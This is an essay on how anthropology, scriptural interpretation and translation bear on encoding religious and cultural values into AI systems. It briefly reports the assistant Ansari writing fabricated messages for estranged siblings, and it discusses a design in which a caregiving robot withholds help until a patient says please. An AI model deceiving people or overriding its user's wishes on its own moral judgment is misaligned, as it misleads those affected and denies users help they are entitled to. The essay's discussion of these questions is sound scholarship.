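Gade worked mostly from texts and interviews. Ethnographers go further by living among the people they study, taking part in daily life and writing down what they see. For most of the twentieth century, they had a narrow idea of morality. In *Ethics / morality*, James Laidlaw (2017) traces it to the sociologist Émile Durkheim, for whom morality consisted of the rules by which a society turns individuals into functioning members. On that view, freedom is a matter of how willingly people do what society requires. This view is little help in understanding people who doubt the rules, face conflicting duties, or aspire to something their neighbours don't value.

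Around 2000, several anthropologists began to study those people in earnest, and the field became known as the anthropology of ethics. MacIntyre was one of their inspirations, though not all of them accepted his whole theory. Laidlaw reads him as holding that a tradition can sustain ethical life only if it is consistent and somebody enforces its orthodoxy. Anand Pandian, who studied a caste in south India, argued against this, and Laidlaw finds him persuasive.

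Michael Lambek prefers the term "the ethical" to "ethics" because he is studying a quality of action, not a body of rules. In *Four Lectures on Ethics* (Lambek, Das and colleagues, 2015), he looks for it in greetings, tones of voice and kept commitments as well as in acts of great courage. Veena Das (2015), in *What Does Ordinary Ethics Look Like?*, finds it in the "small disciplines" by which ordinary people hold life together. Some colleagues object that if ethics is present in all action, the word may mean no more than "social". Laidlaw reports that others suspect a preference for the everyday leads researchers to leave out whatever they don't approve of, including the more extraordinary forms of religious striving.

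Webb Keane's lecture in the same book gives the clearest reasons for distinguishing stated rules from conduct. On the Indonesian island of Sumba, where Keane did fieldwork, a man should marry a woman from his mother's clan, ideally his mother's brother's daughter. Elders negotiate the match, and the clans exchange pigs, horses, gold and ivory. The elderly mother of his host family once asked how his own people married. When he said that couples chose for themselves, that only incest was off limits, and that nobody exchanged goods, she was appalled and exclaimed that Americans "just mate like animals".

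On a list of values, this would appear as a clash between duty and free choice. Keane also finds in her remark an idea many Americans would recognise, that obligations to others restrain a person's will and make her human. The rule is also looser than it sounds. Clans are large, people can define kinship flexibly, and some Sumbanese marry against the rules despite serious social consequences. The Sumbanese also enjoy myths about ancestors who could marry without paying.

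People often can't explain their strongest moral reactions, so asking them for their principles isn't enough. Keane calls verbal report "at best a poor guide" to the sources of people's decisions. He retells a story from the anti-Tamil riots in Sri Lanka, in which a Sinhalese mob stopped a bus to look for Tamils. A Sinhalese woman took the hand of the Tamil man beside her, whom she didn't know, and the mob passed over him. When the bus was safe, she let go and left without a word. No summary of Sinhalese values would have predicted what she did, and the men in the mob may have thought they were the ones defending their community.

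Keane adds that assumptions change when people put them into words. They spread further, as doctrine or a code of conduct, and become easier to criticise, reform and manipulate. Ubuntu seems to be an example. Once it had a name, an "-ism" and a proverb, people could include it in a school syllabus or a court judgment, and they can now include it in an AI prompt.

### What would change in a dataset or a constitution

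Suppose a developer collects training examples about marriage on Sumba. The usual entry would be a rule, such as "A Sumbanese man marries his mother's brother's daughter." An entry in the spirit of Keane's fieldwork would describe one marriage, including the year and district, who negotiated, what the families exchanged, what relatives said afterwards, and whether anyone objected. If a Sumbanese student in Jakarta asked a chatbot about marrying a woman from the wrong clan, a chatbot trained on the rule could answer only that he may not. One trained on a few dozen cases could explain that elders sometimes find a way to reckon the kinship differently, which relative would have to raise it, and what happened to couples who went ahead regardless.

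A developer would also change the written values it trains a model on. Instead of writing "Ubuntu teaches that a person is a person through other persons", the developer could write that many people have explained ubuntu this way since the 1990s, that others use the word to mean a quality of character, and that the model should find out which meaning a user has in mind. The developer could also instruct the model not to mistake official teaching for a description of what believers do.

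Relying only on what people do is just as bad as relying only on their texts. A Catholic can't learn what her Church teaches from whether most couples in her parish use contraception. Lambek doesn't claim to say how people ought to live, so a developer who replaced scripture with field notes would have to get that judgement from somewhere else. The two kinds of evidence belong together, each labelled as teaching or practice.

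An outsider can check fairly quickly whether a guide or dataset presents a tradition as static. If it does, it will have few dates after the founding period and no named places, and nobody in it will break a rule, regret it or argue about it.

### Religion as a rule book

Keane made a related criticism of AI companies in *To make AI morally good, tech companies turn to religion* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. He objected to the conventional idea of religion "as a rule book", which ignores the "messy, practical, ad hoc" ways in which adherents live. He ties that idea to scriptural religion, by which he means mainly Judaism, Christianity and Islam. If companies assume that every religion contains moral principles to extract, they will favour the faiths closest to this model and distort those whose followers don't see them mainly as systems of ethics.

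The two groups aren't that cleanly divided, since Theravada Buddhist monks live by a code of 227 rules and Sikhs revere a scripture as their living teacher. The rule-book view also distorts the Abrahamic faiths, because a Catholic whose father is dying needs more from her tradition than a prohibition. But Keane is probably right about the direction of the bias, because a company that works with text will find far more to use in a faith with a catechism than in one whose members learn by attending funerals and helping their aunts.

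OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that ChatGPT should reflect something like the "weighted average" of humanity's moral view. An average can include only positions that somebody has already turned into comparable statements, so it favours the same faiths, and it represents each of them as it was when the data was collected. Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at Notre Dame, was more impressed, at least by Anthropic's efforts. She attended one of the company's meetings with Christians and praised the rigour of the discussion, which ranged from whether humans have souls to whether third graders should use chatbots. Her account and Keane's criticism can both be true, because a company can hold an excellent discussion and still reduce it to a list of principles.

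### Thick alignment

Schmer-Galunder draws on the same discipline for a more general proposal, "thick alignment", a phrase from the sociologist Alondra Nelson. The phrase comes from "thick description", the anthropologist Clifford Geertz's name for an account of an act that includes what it means to the people involved. Her main example is Geertz's study of cockfights in Bali, where men staked a large part of a year's income at even odds on a bird that was plainly outmatched. They were showing loyalty to their allies and saving face, but an observer who recorded only the bets would call this irrational.

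She challenges three assumptions in current AI work: that developers can infer values from behaviour and quantify them, that the resulting numbers capture what matters, and that a well-specified value is a good target for optimisation. Her point about time is most relevant to static descriptions of a tradition. In many societies, a person who receives a gift must give something in return, but only after a delay, because an immediate return would turn the gift into a purchase. A dataset that recorded only who gave what to whom would not distinguish the two. Similarly, a metric can record what people value now and then keep them from asking whether they still value it.

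Schmer-Galunder recommends giving affected communities authority over how developers interpret their values, protecting some parts of life from optimisation, and making developers accountable to later generations. She fairly calls this a reorientation rather than a roadmap, since she gives no procedure for any of it. Her objection to inferring values from behaviour is too broad as it stands, because Geertz did the same, but with knowledge of the men's families and politics.

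Her own paper also presents some traditions as static. It covers ubuntu in a clause about collective rights and responsibilities, without mentioning the history that Gade found, and describes Aboriginal songlines, which tell how ancestral spirits sang the world into existence, as one continuous practice over at least 50,000 years. Fieldwork doesn't guarantee a better account. The anthropologist Vincent Crapanzano complained in 1986 that Geertz, in his essay on the cockfight, attributes thoughts and feelings to "the Balinese" in general and hardly lets any particular Balinese person speak.

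### The developers' own values

Developers also have customs and unspoken assumptions that affect which parts of a tradition they notice. There is little evidence about them. *Whose Safety?* (2026) classifies 2,182 papers on AI safety and finds that about 1% study people, while 93.8% rely on automated metrics.

One exception is Ahmed and colleagues' 2024 ethnography of the AI safety community, particularly its roots in effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) and longtermism (the view that the distant future matters greatly). They observed its online forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. According to the summary in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), they found close-knit networks, a shared jargon, heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and a small group with outsized influence on policy. They also saw a risk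 that everyone would come to think alike.

The journalist Jasmine Sun has held long off-the-record conversations, which she calls "AI ethnographies", with researchers at the leading laboratories. In notes to a podcast episode, Zershaaneh Qureshi lists some of the beliefs Sun encountered, including optimism for humanity, the conviction that technology will take its course whatever anyone does, fear of a "permanent underclass", and the hope of building a worthy successor to humanity. People with such different views could read the same sentence about human dignity and train quite different models on it.

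Neither study can replace watching a team at work. Forums show what people say in public. Outsiders can't check off-the-record interviews, which are also the kind of verbal report that Keane distrusts. It would be more useful to observe a meeting where somebody has to decide whether a particular answer is disrespectful to Hindus, and to note who speaks, what they look up and who gives way.

Companies may not use such research even when they have it. *PerspectiveCoach* (2026) cites a finding by Khovanskaya and colleagues that ethnographic insights about values often get lost as they move through an organisation. *Towards Creating Infrastructures for Values and Ethics Work* (2025) attributes many of the difficulties of ethics work in software companies to social and organisational factors rather than a lack of tools. So it probably matters a good deal whether the person who did the fieldwork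 is still involved when engineers choose the training data.

### Teachings that adherents consider unchanging

Many believers would reject much of this. Muslims hold that the Qur'an is the word of God and has not changed. Many Christians, Jews and Hindus say something similar about the core of their own faith. To them, a model that assigns a date to every teaching is biased toward a secular historian's view.

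Anthropologists have partly conceded the point. Keane grants that in many communities with formal religious systems, a virtuous life consists of following the rules. Laidlaw notes that careful attention to rules has become a research subject, and cites work on how people in Lebanon use Islamic law to form their own character. Describing such communities as if their rules were superficial and their real ethics lay elsewhere would also misrepresent them.

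A historical claim is also different from a claim about authority. Gade shows when authors began to define ubuntu by a proverb, not whether the proverb is true or binding. A Catholic can accept that the catechism changed in 2018 and still believe that the Church came to understand an old truth better. If she asks what her faith requires, the model should answer from the current teaching and needn't add the history. If she asks whether the Church has always taught it, the model should give her the dates. A good description of the tradition also includes the fact that the faithful regard a teaching as eternal, because that belief is an important part of the tradition.

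Real conflict remains when a tradition makes a historical claim that good evidence contradicts, for instance that believers have always performed a rite in its present form. A model can't endorse such a claim and be accurate, but it can report who believes it and what the evidence is.

### Whether fieldwork can scale

Schmer-Galunder calls fieldwork "impractical" as a method for AI, since it takes one to three years in each place. The largest AI companies could afford it. Two years in each of 200 communities comes to 400 researcher-years, which would cost $40 million at $100,000 a year. The main obstacle may be that the findings are local and go out of date, which leaves the developer with another static picture, though a more detailed one. Even an excellent study of one Sumbanese district in 2026 may mislead a model about the next district, or about the same one in 2040.

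Fieldwork cannot cover all the world's traditions, but a developer can use it selectively to find out where written summaries are wrong. Gade corrected a widespread account of ubuntu with a keyword search, some interviews and four stays in Africa, none longer than about five months. Much of the fieldwork has already been done. Laidlaw's survey cites studies of meditation in Thai monasteries, lay Buddhists in China and queer activists in India, and a developer could read these before paying for anything new.

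New fieldwork is probably most worth funding where many people will ask for advice, a mistake would do them serious harm, and the available texts are old or written mostly by outsiders. Elsewhere, an AI assistant can ask the user how her own family or congregation usually handles the matter. Her answer will be partial, like any verbal report, but more recent than the textbook.

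## Choosing and quoting texts without proof-texting

Fieldwork can show where a written summary is wrong, but developers will still work mostly from texts and must decide which ones to quote. Proof-texting means quoting a passage out of context to support a conclusion already reached. It takes at least four forms.

The crudest form of proof-texting is quoting a verse without its context. The words "There is no God" appear in Psalm 14, but they are what the fool says in his heart. Selective translation is harder to spot, because the writer chooses among several defensible translations to suit her argument. Other writers leave out the commentary and treat a text as self-explanatory, though readers within the tradition never did. According to the introduction to *Confucius Analects With Traditional Commentaries* (2024), teachers and students probably recited the passages aloud and discussed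 them, and the written commentaries replaced that discussion. Readers who get only the bare text come away with "fortune cookie" wisdom. A writer can also present a text as representative of a tradition that rarely uses it. The Gospel of Thomas is a genuine ancient text about Jesus, but no major church includes it in its Bible, so it is poor evidence of what Christians teach.

Quoting a text accurately does not prevent proof-texting. The Islamic assistant Ansari, for example, cited a genuine dispensation for lying to make peace when it wrote fabricated messages for two estranged siblings.

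### The stolen sheep

Analects 13.18, the passage about the sheep thief's son, shows how much can depend on a few words. Confucius says that fathers and sons among his people cover for each other, then adds that uprightness lies in this.

Authors look to the Analects for rules that machines could follow, as Liu (2023) does for robots in *Confucian Robotic Ethics*. An author who wants to show that a home assistant should never report its owner to the police could quote James Legge's translation, reproduced in the blog post *Filial Piety, Fathers & Sons Revisited*, in which the son "conceals the misconduct of the father", and conclude that Confucians put loyalty above the law. An author who distrusts Confucian values could use the same line to show that they breed corruption. Chinese philosophers have debated roughly this question since the early 2000s. *Why an Upright Son Does Not Disclose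 His Father Stealing a Sheep* (Huang, 2017) recounts how Liu Qingping blamed the passage, along with two from Mencius, for corruption past and present, and how Guo Qiyong defended it.

They disagree about the meaning of three words:

| Word | Common reading | Rival readings |
|---|---|---|
| *rang* | steal | keep a stray sheep without looking for its owner |
| *yin* | conceal | not disclose; straighten, as a frame straightens bent wood; get rid of |
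| *zhi* | upright, meaning impartial | true to one's feelings; making the crooked straight |

Most of the evidence seems to be against translating *yin* as "straighten", a convenient reading that removes the scandal by having Confucius tell the son to reform his father. Khaw (2024), in *Revisiting "Concealment of Family Faults" in the Analects*, concludes from the book's usage that the word means concealing, but that concealing a crime is not condoning it. Huang prefers "not disclose", because a son can keep quiet without covering anything up. On his reading, silence preserves the closeness the son needs to persuade his father to return the sheep.

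Huang gets the idea of persuading the father to change his ways from Analects 4.18; the passage itself doesn't mention it. In 4.18, Confucius tells children to remonstrate gently with parents who do wrong. If the parents won't listen, the child should stay reverent and "not go against", but the Chinese doesn't specify whom or what the child should not go against. The Han dynasty scholar Zheng Xuan took it to mean the parents, and cited a rule that a child who has protested three times in vain should follow them in tears. Zhu Xi, a thousand years later, took it to mean the child's own intention to remonstrate, so on his reading the child has to keep trying.

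Other classics also contain passages that support each side. In the *Classic of Filial Piety*, Confucius scorns the idea that obedience is enough. A passage in the *Book of Rites*, as Huang translates it, tells children not to remonstrate at all, and Huang dismisses it as clearly not Confucius's view. He also cites Mencius's story about the sage-king Shun, whose father has killed a man. Shun doesn't stop his minister of justice from making the arrest, which Huang takes as evidence that a filial son never obstructs justice. But Shun then gives up his throne and secretly carries his father to the seashore, which seems to obstruct justice.

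The passage may not be the oldest version of the story. Weingarten (2014) argues in *Delinquent Fathers and Philology Lun Yu 13.18 and Related Texts* that it most likely derives from the version in *Lü's Spring and Autumn*, a compendium from the third century BCE, or from a close relative of that version. In that version, the son reports his father, offers to take the punishment himself, and then avoids it by pointing out how trustworthy and filial he has been. Confucius complains that the son has used one father to win a double reputation. He is objecting to the son's vanity, so the story doesn't show what he would have thought of a son who testified out of conscience.

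Some conclusions still hold. In the standard text, Confucius disapproves of a son who gives evidence against his father over a sheep. He doesn't tell the son to lie to investigators, or the authorities to drop the case. He is talking about fathers and sons, not home assistants. An author could fairly cite the passage to show that an influential line of Confucian thought gives relatives a reason not to report each other, but would need a separate argument to derive a rule for machines.

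Elder's *What Confucian Ethics Can Teach Us About Designing Caregiving Robots* is an example of such an argument. One of her cases is Nina, a fictional stroke patient who shouts at her daughter, and whose robot won't help until she says please. Elder reads filial piety through Mencius and modern interpreters, finds in it a duty to remonstrate with elders, and concludes that robots shouldn't reinforce a patient's preferences when that damages her relationships. Her claim that Confucian thinkers reject unquestioning obedience is well supported, since even Zheng Xuan's rule required three protests. The commentators disagree about what to do when the parent still refuses, which is the situation Nina's robot is in.

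### Varshney and context-specific duty

In *Decolonial AI Alignment* (2024), IBM researcher Kush Varshney draws on Hindu thought for a whole method of alignment. He accuses AI companies of "ethical essentialism", meaning that they treat one ethic, in practice a Western one, as correct for everybody. This is a different mistake from essentialism about a tradition. His alternative starts from a Hindu distinction between *sādhāraṇa-dharma*, duties common to everyone, such as truthfulness and not harming living beings, and *viśeṣa-dharma*, duties that depend on a person's situation. For example, a soldier can believe in non-harm and still kill enemies in battle.

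In his design, communities write their values into adapters, which are small add-on sets of model weights. They keep the adapters in an open library, and a controller picks one or more to suit the context of each request.

Varshney relies mostly on modern interpreters, such as the religion scholar Arti Dhand and the politician and author Shashi Tharoor, and adds single verses. To show that Hinduism is open, he cites Rig Veda 1.164.46, which he renders as "there are many wise ways to reach the one truth". In the hymn, the poet lists gods, including Indra, Varuna and Agni, and adds that the wise speak in many ways of what is one, so the verse is about names for the divine. Modern Hindus have often read it as support for religious tolerance, so Varshney's use has precedent, but that reading doesn't by itself support the claim that right and wrong vary with context.

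Varshney also cites Bhagavad Gita 18.63, where the god Krishna tells the warrior Arjuna to reflect and then do as he wishes. Three verses later, Krishna tells him to abandon all other duties and take refuge in him alone. Earlier in the chapter, Krishna assigns different duties to each of the four *varnas*, the traditional social classes. The passage on *varnas* is the most awkward counter-text for Varshney because it is an example of *viśeṣa-dharma*, and he himself lists "station" among the things on which a person's duty depends.

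He reports the objection that Hindu ethics has served to oppress Dalits and tribal peoples, and the reply that reformers can separate Hinduism from caste. He admits that his picture may be "idyllic" and that he is a layman in moral philosophy. But he writes that Hinduism does not aim to identify universal principles, shortly before describing *sādhāraṇa-dharma* as universal.

One way to test whether a borrowed concept affects a system is to delete the word and check what changes. Without *viśeṣa-dharma*, Varshney's library and controller would run exactly as before on the instruction "apply different rules in different contexts". The concept could have more effect. Following Dhand, Varshney notes that the Hindu ideal condemns favouring one's own children as selfish, whereas care ethics, a Western school, gives them preference. An adapter based on the Hindu ideal would give parents noticeably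 different advice. Varshney also wants models to learn morality from epics and not only from commands, an idea a secular designer might not have had, though he concedes that nobody yet knows how to do it well.

### ArGen's dharma score

In *ArGen*, Madan (2025) went further and trained a model. The ArGen system turns written policies into code that scores a model's answers during training. In the main demonstration, Madan used it to train a small Llama model as a medical assistant guided by "Dharmic ethics". *Ahimsa*, or non-harm, became a score for medical safety, such as referring urgent cases to a doctor, and *dharma* became one for staying on medical topics.

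The code adds up the weighted scores for ahimsa, dharma and helpfulness, multiplies the sum by a scope factor between 0 and 1, and subtracts a penalty for serious violations. For example, a user might ask about a persistent cough and a phone plan, and get an answer that covers both. If the answer scores 0.9 for ahimsa, 0.2 for dharma and 0.8 for helpfulness, with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the sum is 0.66. If the code classes the phone advice as a severe violation, the factor is 0 and the penalty is 1, so the reward is −1.

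The model learned the rule in training. On 100 test scenarios, answers with scope violations fell from 34% to 4%. The ahimsa score rose slightly, from 0.77 to 0.81, and helpfulness fell from 0.60 to 0.55.

Madan names the Gita as a source, but the case study doesn't quote a verse, and the poem's influence is hard to see. The Gita opens with a conflict between ahimsa and dharma. Arjuna can't bear to kill his relatives, and Krishna tells him that his duty as a warrior is to fight. Readers have argued ever since about whether the battle is literal. ArGen settles any such conflict with a weighted sum, but Madan's weights are inconsistent. One section assigns 40% to dharma because staying in scope matters most, and another assigns 40% to ahimsa because safety matters most.

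Madan calls the translation of philosophy into rules "inherently reductive", presents his version as one person's interpretation, and says that he grew up with these traditions but has no academic credentials in them. He writes that a real deployment should take its principles from a collaborative process. He also points out that the same mechanism could enforce the EU AI Act. That is a strength in an engineering tool, but it also shows that the concept of dharma isn't needed, because the model would learn the same behaviour if the dharma check were renamed "scope check".

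### Invented scripture

Language models often quote passages that don't exist, a mistake human authors usually avoid. For *IslamicEval 2025* (Mubarak, Malhas and colleagues, 2025), experts in Islamic studies checked six models' answers to 251 questions. The prompt told the models to cite evidence from the Qur'an and from hadith, the reports of what Muhammad said and did.

| Model | Verses quoted correctly | Hadiths quoted correctly |
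|---|---|---|
| ALLaM 7B | 84% | 59% |
| Gemma 2 9B, fine-tuned, with retrieval | 82% | 63% |
| Gemma 2 9B, fine-tuned | 65% | 38% |
| Jais 13B | 42% | 27% |
| Qwen3 8B | 7% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5% | 0.5% |

Llama produced 564 hadiths, of which three were correct. The models tested were small, and the largest commercial ones probably do much better. The scoring was also strict, since a wrong vowel mark could count as an error. But it didn't cover verse numbers or narrators' names, so the true rate of faulty citations may be higher.

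Repairing a bad quotation is much harder than spotting one. Mubarak and colleagues ran a competition in which the best detection system classified 90% of quotations correctly. The best correction system scored 68.2%, while labelling every error as beyond repair would have scored 67.5%. The organizers recommend preventing errors by making models draw on authentic sources as they write, and the two Gemma rows suggest this helps.

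In *When the Model Shouldn't Cite*, Rushdi, Khan and Akengin propose a method for checking quotations that compares seven sets of model verdicts on each one and withholds judgement when the verdicts differ too much. This won't catch a misquotation so common online that all the models have learned it.

More recent work has looked at subtler faults. *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* (July 2026) found that missing hadith numbers, unnamed scholars and overconfident accounts of disputed rulings were much more common than fabrication. A reference to "Sahih al-Bukhari" with no number leaves the reader to search more than 7,000 reports. *Halluscoring 2026* (September 2026), which describes a competition, includes answers that are right on the main point but have the wrong verse number, quotation or attribution. A user who knows the main point is true has little reason to check these details.

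### Checking a quotation

A developer wants to quote the Qur'anic sentence "There is no compulsion in religion" in a model's written values as Islamic support for user autonomy. Five checks would show her what the sentence can support.

1. Find the words in a named edition, and record the chapter, verse and translator. This one is 2:256. An invented quotation fails here. For a text with several early versions, she should compare them too, as Weingarten does with the sheep story.

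2. Read the context. The verse goes on to say that the right way now stands clear of error, so it doesn't treat all choices as equally good.

3. Read at least two commentators who disagree. The classical commentator al-Tabari reports that some early authorities linked the verse to families in Medina who wanted to force their children into Islam, while others thought that later commands to fight had superseded it.

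4. Look for the counter-text that an opponent within the tradition would cite. Here it is probably 9:29, which commands Muslims to fight certain people until they pay a tax.

5. Find out how adherents use the passage now. Many Muslims cite it for freedom of belief, though some states still punish apostasy in the name of Islamic law.

She can keep the quotation if she rewrites the sentence around it. She could accurately write that many Muslims today cite 2:256 for freedom of belief, and that classical scholars often read it more narrowly. Claiming that Islam teaches user autonomy would be inaccurate, because the verse is about faith, not about whether a chatbot should question somebody's diet.

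### When believers quote selectively

Believers routinely quote selectively, so it is fair to ask why developers should meet a higher standard. A preacher builds a sermon on one verse. Huang sets aside a passage that doesn't fit. B. R. Ambedkar, the champion of Dalit rights, interpreted the Gita in opposition to its admirers. Varshney quotes Tharoor's image of Hindu thought as a library where no book goes out of print and any reader may add a new commentary. Without new readings of old texts, most traditions would have stopped developing long ago.

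All of that is true, and it justifies new readings that are presented as new. Huang cites the commentators he rejects, so his opponents can answer him. As a Hindu, Varshney is entitled to propose that Hindus understand *viśeṣa-dharma* as a basis for open AI. But when he writes that Hinduism uniquely meets his requirements, he is making a factual claim about the tradition, which readers may check against its other texts, including the law books that rank people by birth.

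The difference matters more when the reading comes from a model. A congregation can argue with its preacher or find another one, but a chatbot can give the same selective reading to millions of people, many of whom have never read the book, and it will usually sound like a reference work. A developer who wants to use a creative rereading should have the model name the person who proposed it and mention the older reading.

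The checks are also biased. Educated men wrote most commentaries, and some believers, including many Protestants, hold that readers don't need commentaries to understand scripture. A developer who gives a Baptist Aquinas's interpretation of a verse adds context that the Baptist's church may not recognise. For such users, sermons and study guides from their own denomination are better evidence of how their community reads the text.

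## Translating ethical terms that have no equivalent

Even a carefully checked quotation may contain an ethical term with no single English equivalent, such as *ren* in Confucian texts, *dharma* in Hindu ones, *maslaha* in Islamic law, or *ubuntu*. The translator's choice of words affects what English readers take the tradition to teach and how a model trained mostly on English represents it.

### What "untranslatable" can mean

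Sometimes only a word is missing. English speakers borrowed *Schadenfreude* from German, but "pleasure at someone else's misfortune" conveys it well enough.

*Dharma* is harder to translate because it covers ideas that English splits among several words. Depending on the passage, it can mean duty, law, virtue, religion or the order of the world. A translator who picks the best English word each time hides the fact that the author used one word throughout.

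The hardest terms to translate belong to practices the reader doesn't know. A translator could call the goods that Sumbanese clans exchange at a marriage a "bride price", but a reader who knows exchange only as buying and selling will picture a sale.

The French philosopher Barbara Cassin edited a dictionary of untranslatable terms. *The Energy of the Untranslatables* gives her definition of an untranslatable as "that which one never stops (not) translating". On this view, such a word may have many translations, but none is final. English versions of *ren* include benevolence, humanity, goodness and perfect virtue, and scholars are still proposing others.

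### Four options

*Maslaha* literally means something like "benefit", and translators often write "public interest". The jurist al-Ghazali (d. 1111) used it more narrowly to mean protecting the purposes of the law, which he listed as religion, life, intellect, lineage and property. A developer writing guidance for an Islamic assistant has to choose how to translate the term.

| Option | Example | What it loses |
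|---|---|---|
| Borrow the word | "Consider *maslaha*." | All meaning, for a reader who doesn't know the word |
| Gloss it | "Consider *maslaha* (benefit as Islamic law defines it)." | The disputes over that definition |
| Substitute a near equivalent | "Consider the public interest." | The connection with the purposes of the law |
| Describe its use | "Jurists appeal to *maslaha* when the texts are silent, and disagree about how much it can justify." | Brevity, and any uses the writer left out |

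Substituting a familiar English term is the riskiest approach because the result reads so naturally. If *maslaha* is translated as "public interest", a model told to serve it might approve of a loan scheme that charges interest because the scheme would create jobs. Most Islamic jurists would reply that a benefit contrary to a clear scriptural text isn't *maslaha*.

Borrowing a term can also mislead, especially when the script changes. The Confucian virtue *ren* and the ordinary Chinese word for a person are written with different characters but look the same in plain Roman letters. A model will also fill in a borrowed word's meaning from its training data, which for *ubuntu* probably means the proverb. A gloss can replace the word it was supposed to explain, as that proverb did in the 1990s. A more modest gloss gives two translations and leaves the choice open, as the title of ChinAI's *AI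 Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* does with a Chinese word that covers both safety and security.

In a model's written values, it is probably best to first explain at some length how the term is used, and to use the original word after that. In conversation, a near equivalent is fine when the difference in meaning doesn't matter.

### Quasi-universals

In their contribution to *Transcultural (Post)Comparative Philosophy, Part 1*, Jaap van Brakel and Lin Ma reject the common assumption that two words translate each other because they share a core of meaning. They start from Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea of family resemblance. Chess, football and patience are all games, but it is hard to find one feature that all games share. Games resemble each other in overlapping ways, as relatives do.

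Van Brakel and Ma think that words in different languages can be related without being equivalent. The Chinese *nù* and the English "anger" differ in many respects, but an English speaker can stretch "anger" to cover much of what *nù* covers, and a Chinese speaker can do the reverse. They write the pair as "*nù*//anger" and call it a quasi-universal, meaning a working hypothesis that connects two languages and rests on practices that speakers of both can recognise. They don't claim that all humans share one concept of anger.

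The English "games", the German *Spiele* and the Chinese *yóuxì* form three pairs, and each pair is a different quasi-universal. A good Arabic–English translation followed by a good English–Chinese one may therefore still produce a poor Arabic–Chinese one, which is a risk for a company that translates everything through English.

Van Brakel and Ma recommend leaving most general terms untranslated. Their example is *qíng*, which translators often render as "emotion". Classical lists of *qíng* include delight, anger and grief, but the philosopher Xunzi also counted the eyes' desire for fine sights and the mouth's desire for flavours. *Qíng* and "emotion" therefore group things differently, and it is safer to connect the languages through particular cases such as anger and grief. Leaving a term untranslated is hard to do consistently. The translators of an article by Tang Yijie said they would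 leave *qíng* untranslated, then used "emotion" and its relatives 38 times. Eric Hutton chose "dispositions" for his 2014 translation of Xunzi and went back to *qíng* two years later.

The same method would work for *ren*. Mencius says that anyone who saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm and compassion, and he calls that feeling the beginning of *ren*. An English reader recognises the alarm and can learn from there what else Mencius included in the virtue. A few dozen such cases would teach a model more about *ren* than translating it as "benevolence" would.

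One weakness of the proposal is that van Brakel and Ma offer no fixed rule for separating particular terms from general ones, even though almost any two things resemble each other in some way. They admit that desire fits neither level easily, and that even the seemingly simple pair "*lè*//happiness" may not hold once a reader learns how *lè* connects with music and serenity. A constitution that left every general term in its original language would also be unreadable, so the method is best kept for the few words on which a dispute depends.

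### When English principles enter other languages

English ethical terms can also be difficult to translate. Companies and governments publish AI principles that use words such as "trustworthy", "fairness" and "privacy", and often treat translating them as a clerical task.

Wong (2025), in *Confucian ‘Trustworthy AI’*, argues that the debate over trustworthy AI relies on a thin idea of trust that ignores culture. He turns to the Confucian virtue *xin*. Sung (2020), in *Xin*, says that *xin* broadly resembles trustworthiness, but that a person who has it must also make sure that the way she presents herself matches the way she is. This would be a demanding standard for AI, because a companion app could keep every promise in its terms of service and still fail if it presents itself as a friend but exists to sell subscriptions. Sung is analysing a person's psychology, however, so anyone who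 applies *xin* to software has to decide what the self-presentation should match. The company's purpose in building the product seems the best choice.

Chinese officials don't necessarily have any of this in mind. Their usual term for "trustworthy" is *kexin*, which contains the character *xin* but is an ordinary modern word. MacroPolo (2021) examined a white paper on trustworthy AI from a Chinese government research academy and the company JD, and found that its definition largely agreed with international ones.

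The *White Paper on Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* also shows how much a translator can change. MacroPolo's English list of its principles includes "data protection" and "diversity and inclusiveness". The translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has "privacy protection" and "diversity and tolerance", though the translators may have been working from different passages. "Data protection" and "privacy protection" could lead to quite different rules, because a firm can protect data from thieves while knowing a great deal about its customers.

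English speakers disagree about what the source terms mean. *The epistemologies of trust* (2026) finds no common definition of "trustworthy AI" and distinguishes four views of trust, as a matter of measurement, social relationships, power or everyday checking. The meaning of "fair" may be even less settled. In The World's *It's possible to translate the untranslatable — if you have enough time* (2014), the literary scholar Michael Wood says he knows no equivalent in German, Spanish or French, and that being fair can sometimes mean departing from the rules. CSET reproduces a list of principles from the American standards agency NIST, which pairs "fair" with managing harmful bias, a much narrower idea.

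An Arabic translator could render "fairness" as *adl*, the justice that the Qur'an demands of rulers and witnesses, or as *insaf*, which is closer to giving each side its due. The usual word for "privacy", *khususiyya*, also means specificity, as in "cultural specificity". Classical jurists didn't use it, but their rules against spying and against entering a house without permission protected much of what we now call privacy. The Chinese word for privacy, *yinsi*, begins with *yin* ("conceal"), the word used in the stolen sheep story, and once suggested a shameful secret. Chinese lawyers now use *yinsi* much as lawyers elsewhere use "privacy", so a word's history doesn't determine its present meaning.

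It is also easy to read too much into a translation. Di Toro (2026), in *The Morally Noble Person is not a Tool*, contrasts the European Union's "human-centric" AI with the "people-centered" AI of a 2022 Chinese position paper. Di Toro considers it a meaningful difference that the European guidelines give humans a unique moral primacy and the Chinese paper doesn't mention one. But an omission from a short diplomatic document is weak evidence, and the Chinese phrase, *yi ren wei ben*, literally means taking people as the root.

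### Whether the language of a prompt changes the verdict

Models' judgments may also vary with the language of the prompt. Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, gave psychological tests to OpenAI's GPT and Baidu's ERNIE. The models' answers put more weight on relationships and context in Chinese than in English, where they were more independent and analytic.

Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of "cultural tendencies" in LLMs*, objected that the earlier finding rested on two models and 4–12 questions per task. They tested eight models on 30–60 items in each of four main experiments and found no overall effect of prompt language. They had to write their own questions, so their study isn't an exact repetition. In one experiment, they also told the models to answer as an average Chinese person in both languages, which could itself have removed a difference.

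In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave an American and a Chinese model eight tasks in both English and Chinese, running each task 100 times per model and language. They compared the results with 18 findings about East Asians and North Americans. Switching the language reproduced the human pattern in eight cases, contradicted it in seven and made no difference in three. For instance, the models listed more objects in a picture when prompted in English, although Japanese viewers mention more background detail than Americans do.

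Those experiments measure cultural style, while *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) tested moral verdicts. In one of its dilemmas, wealthy parents refuse to support their son's pregnant girlfriend unless she takes a paternity test. A model's verdict was against the parents in English and in their favor in Chinese.

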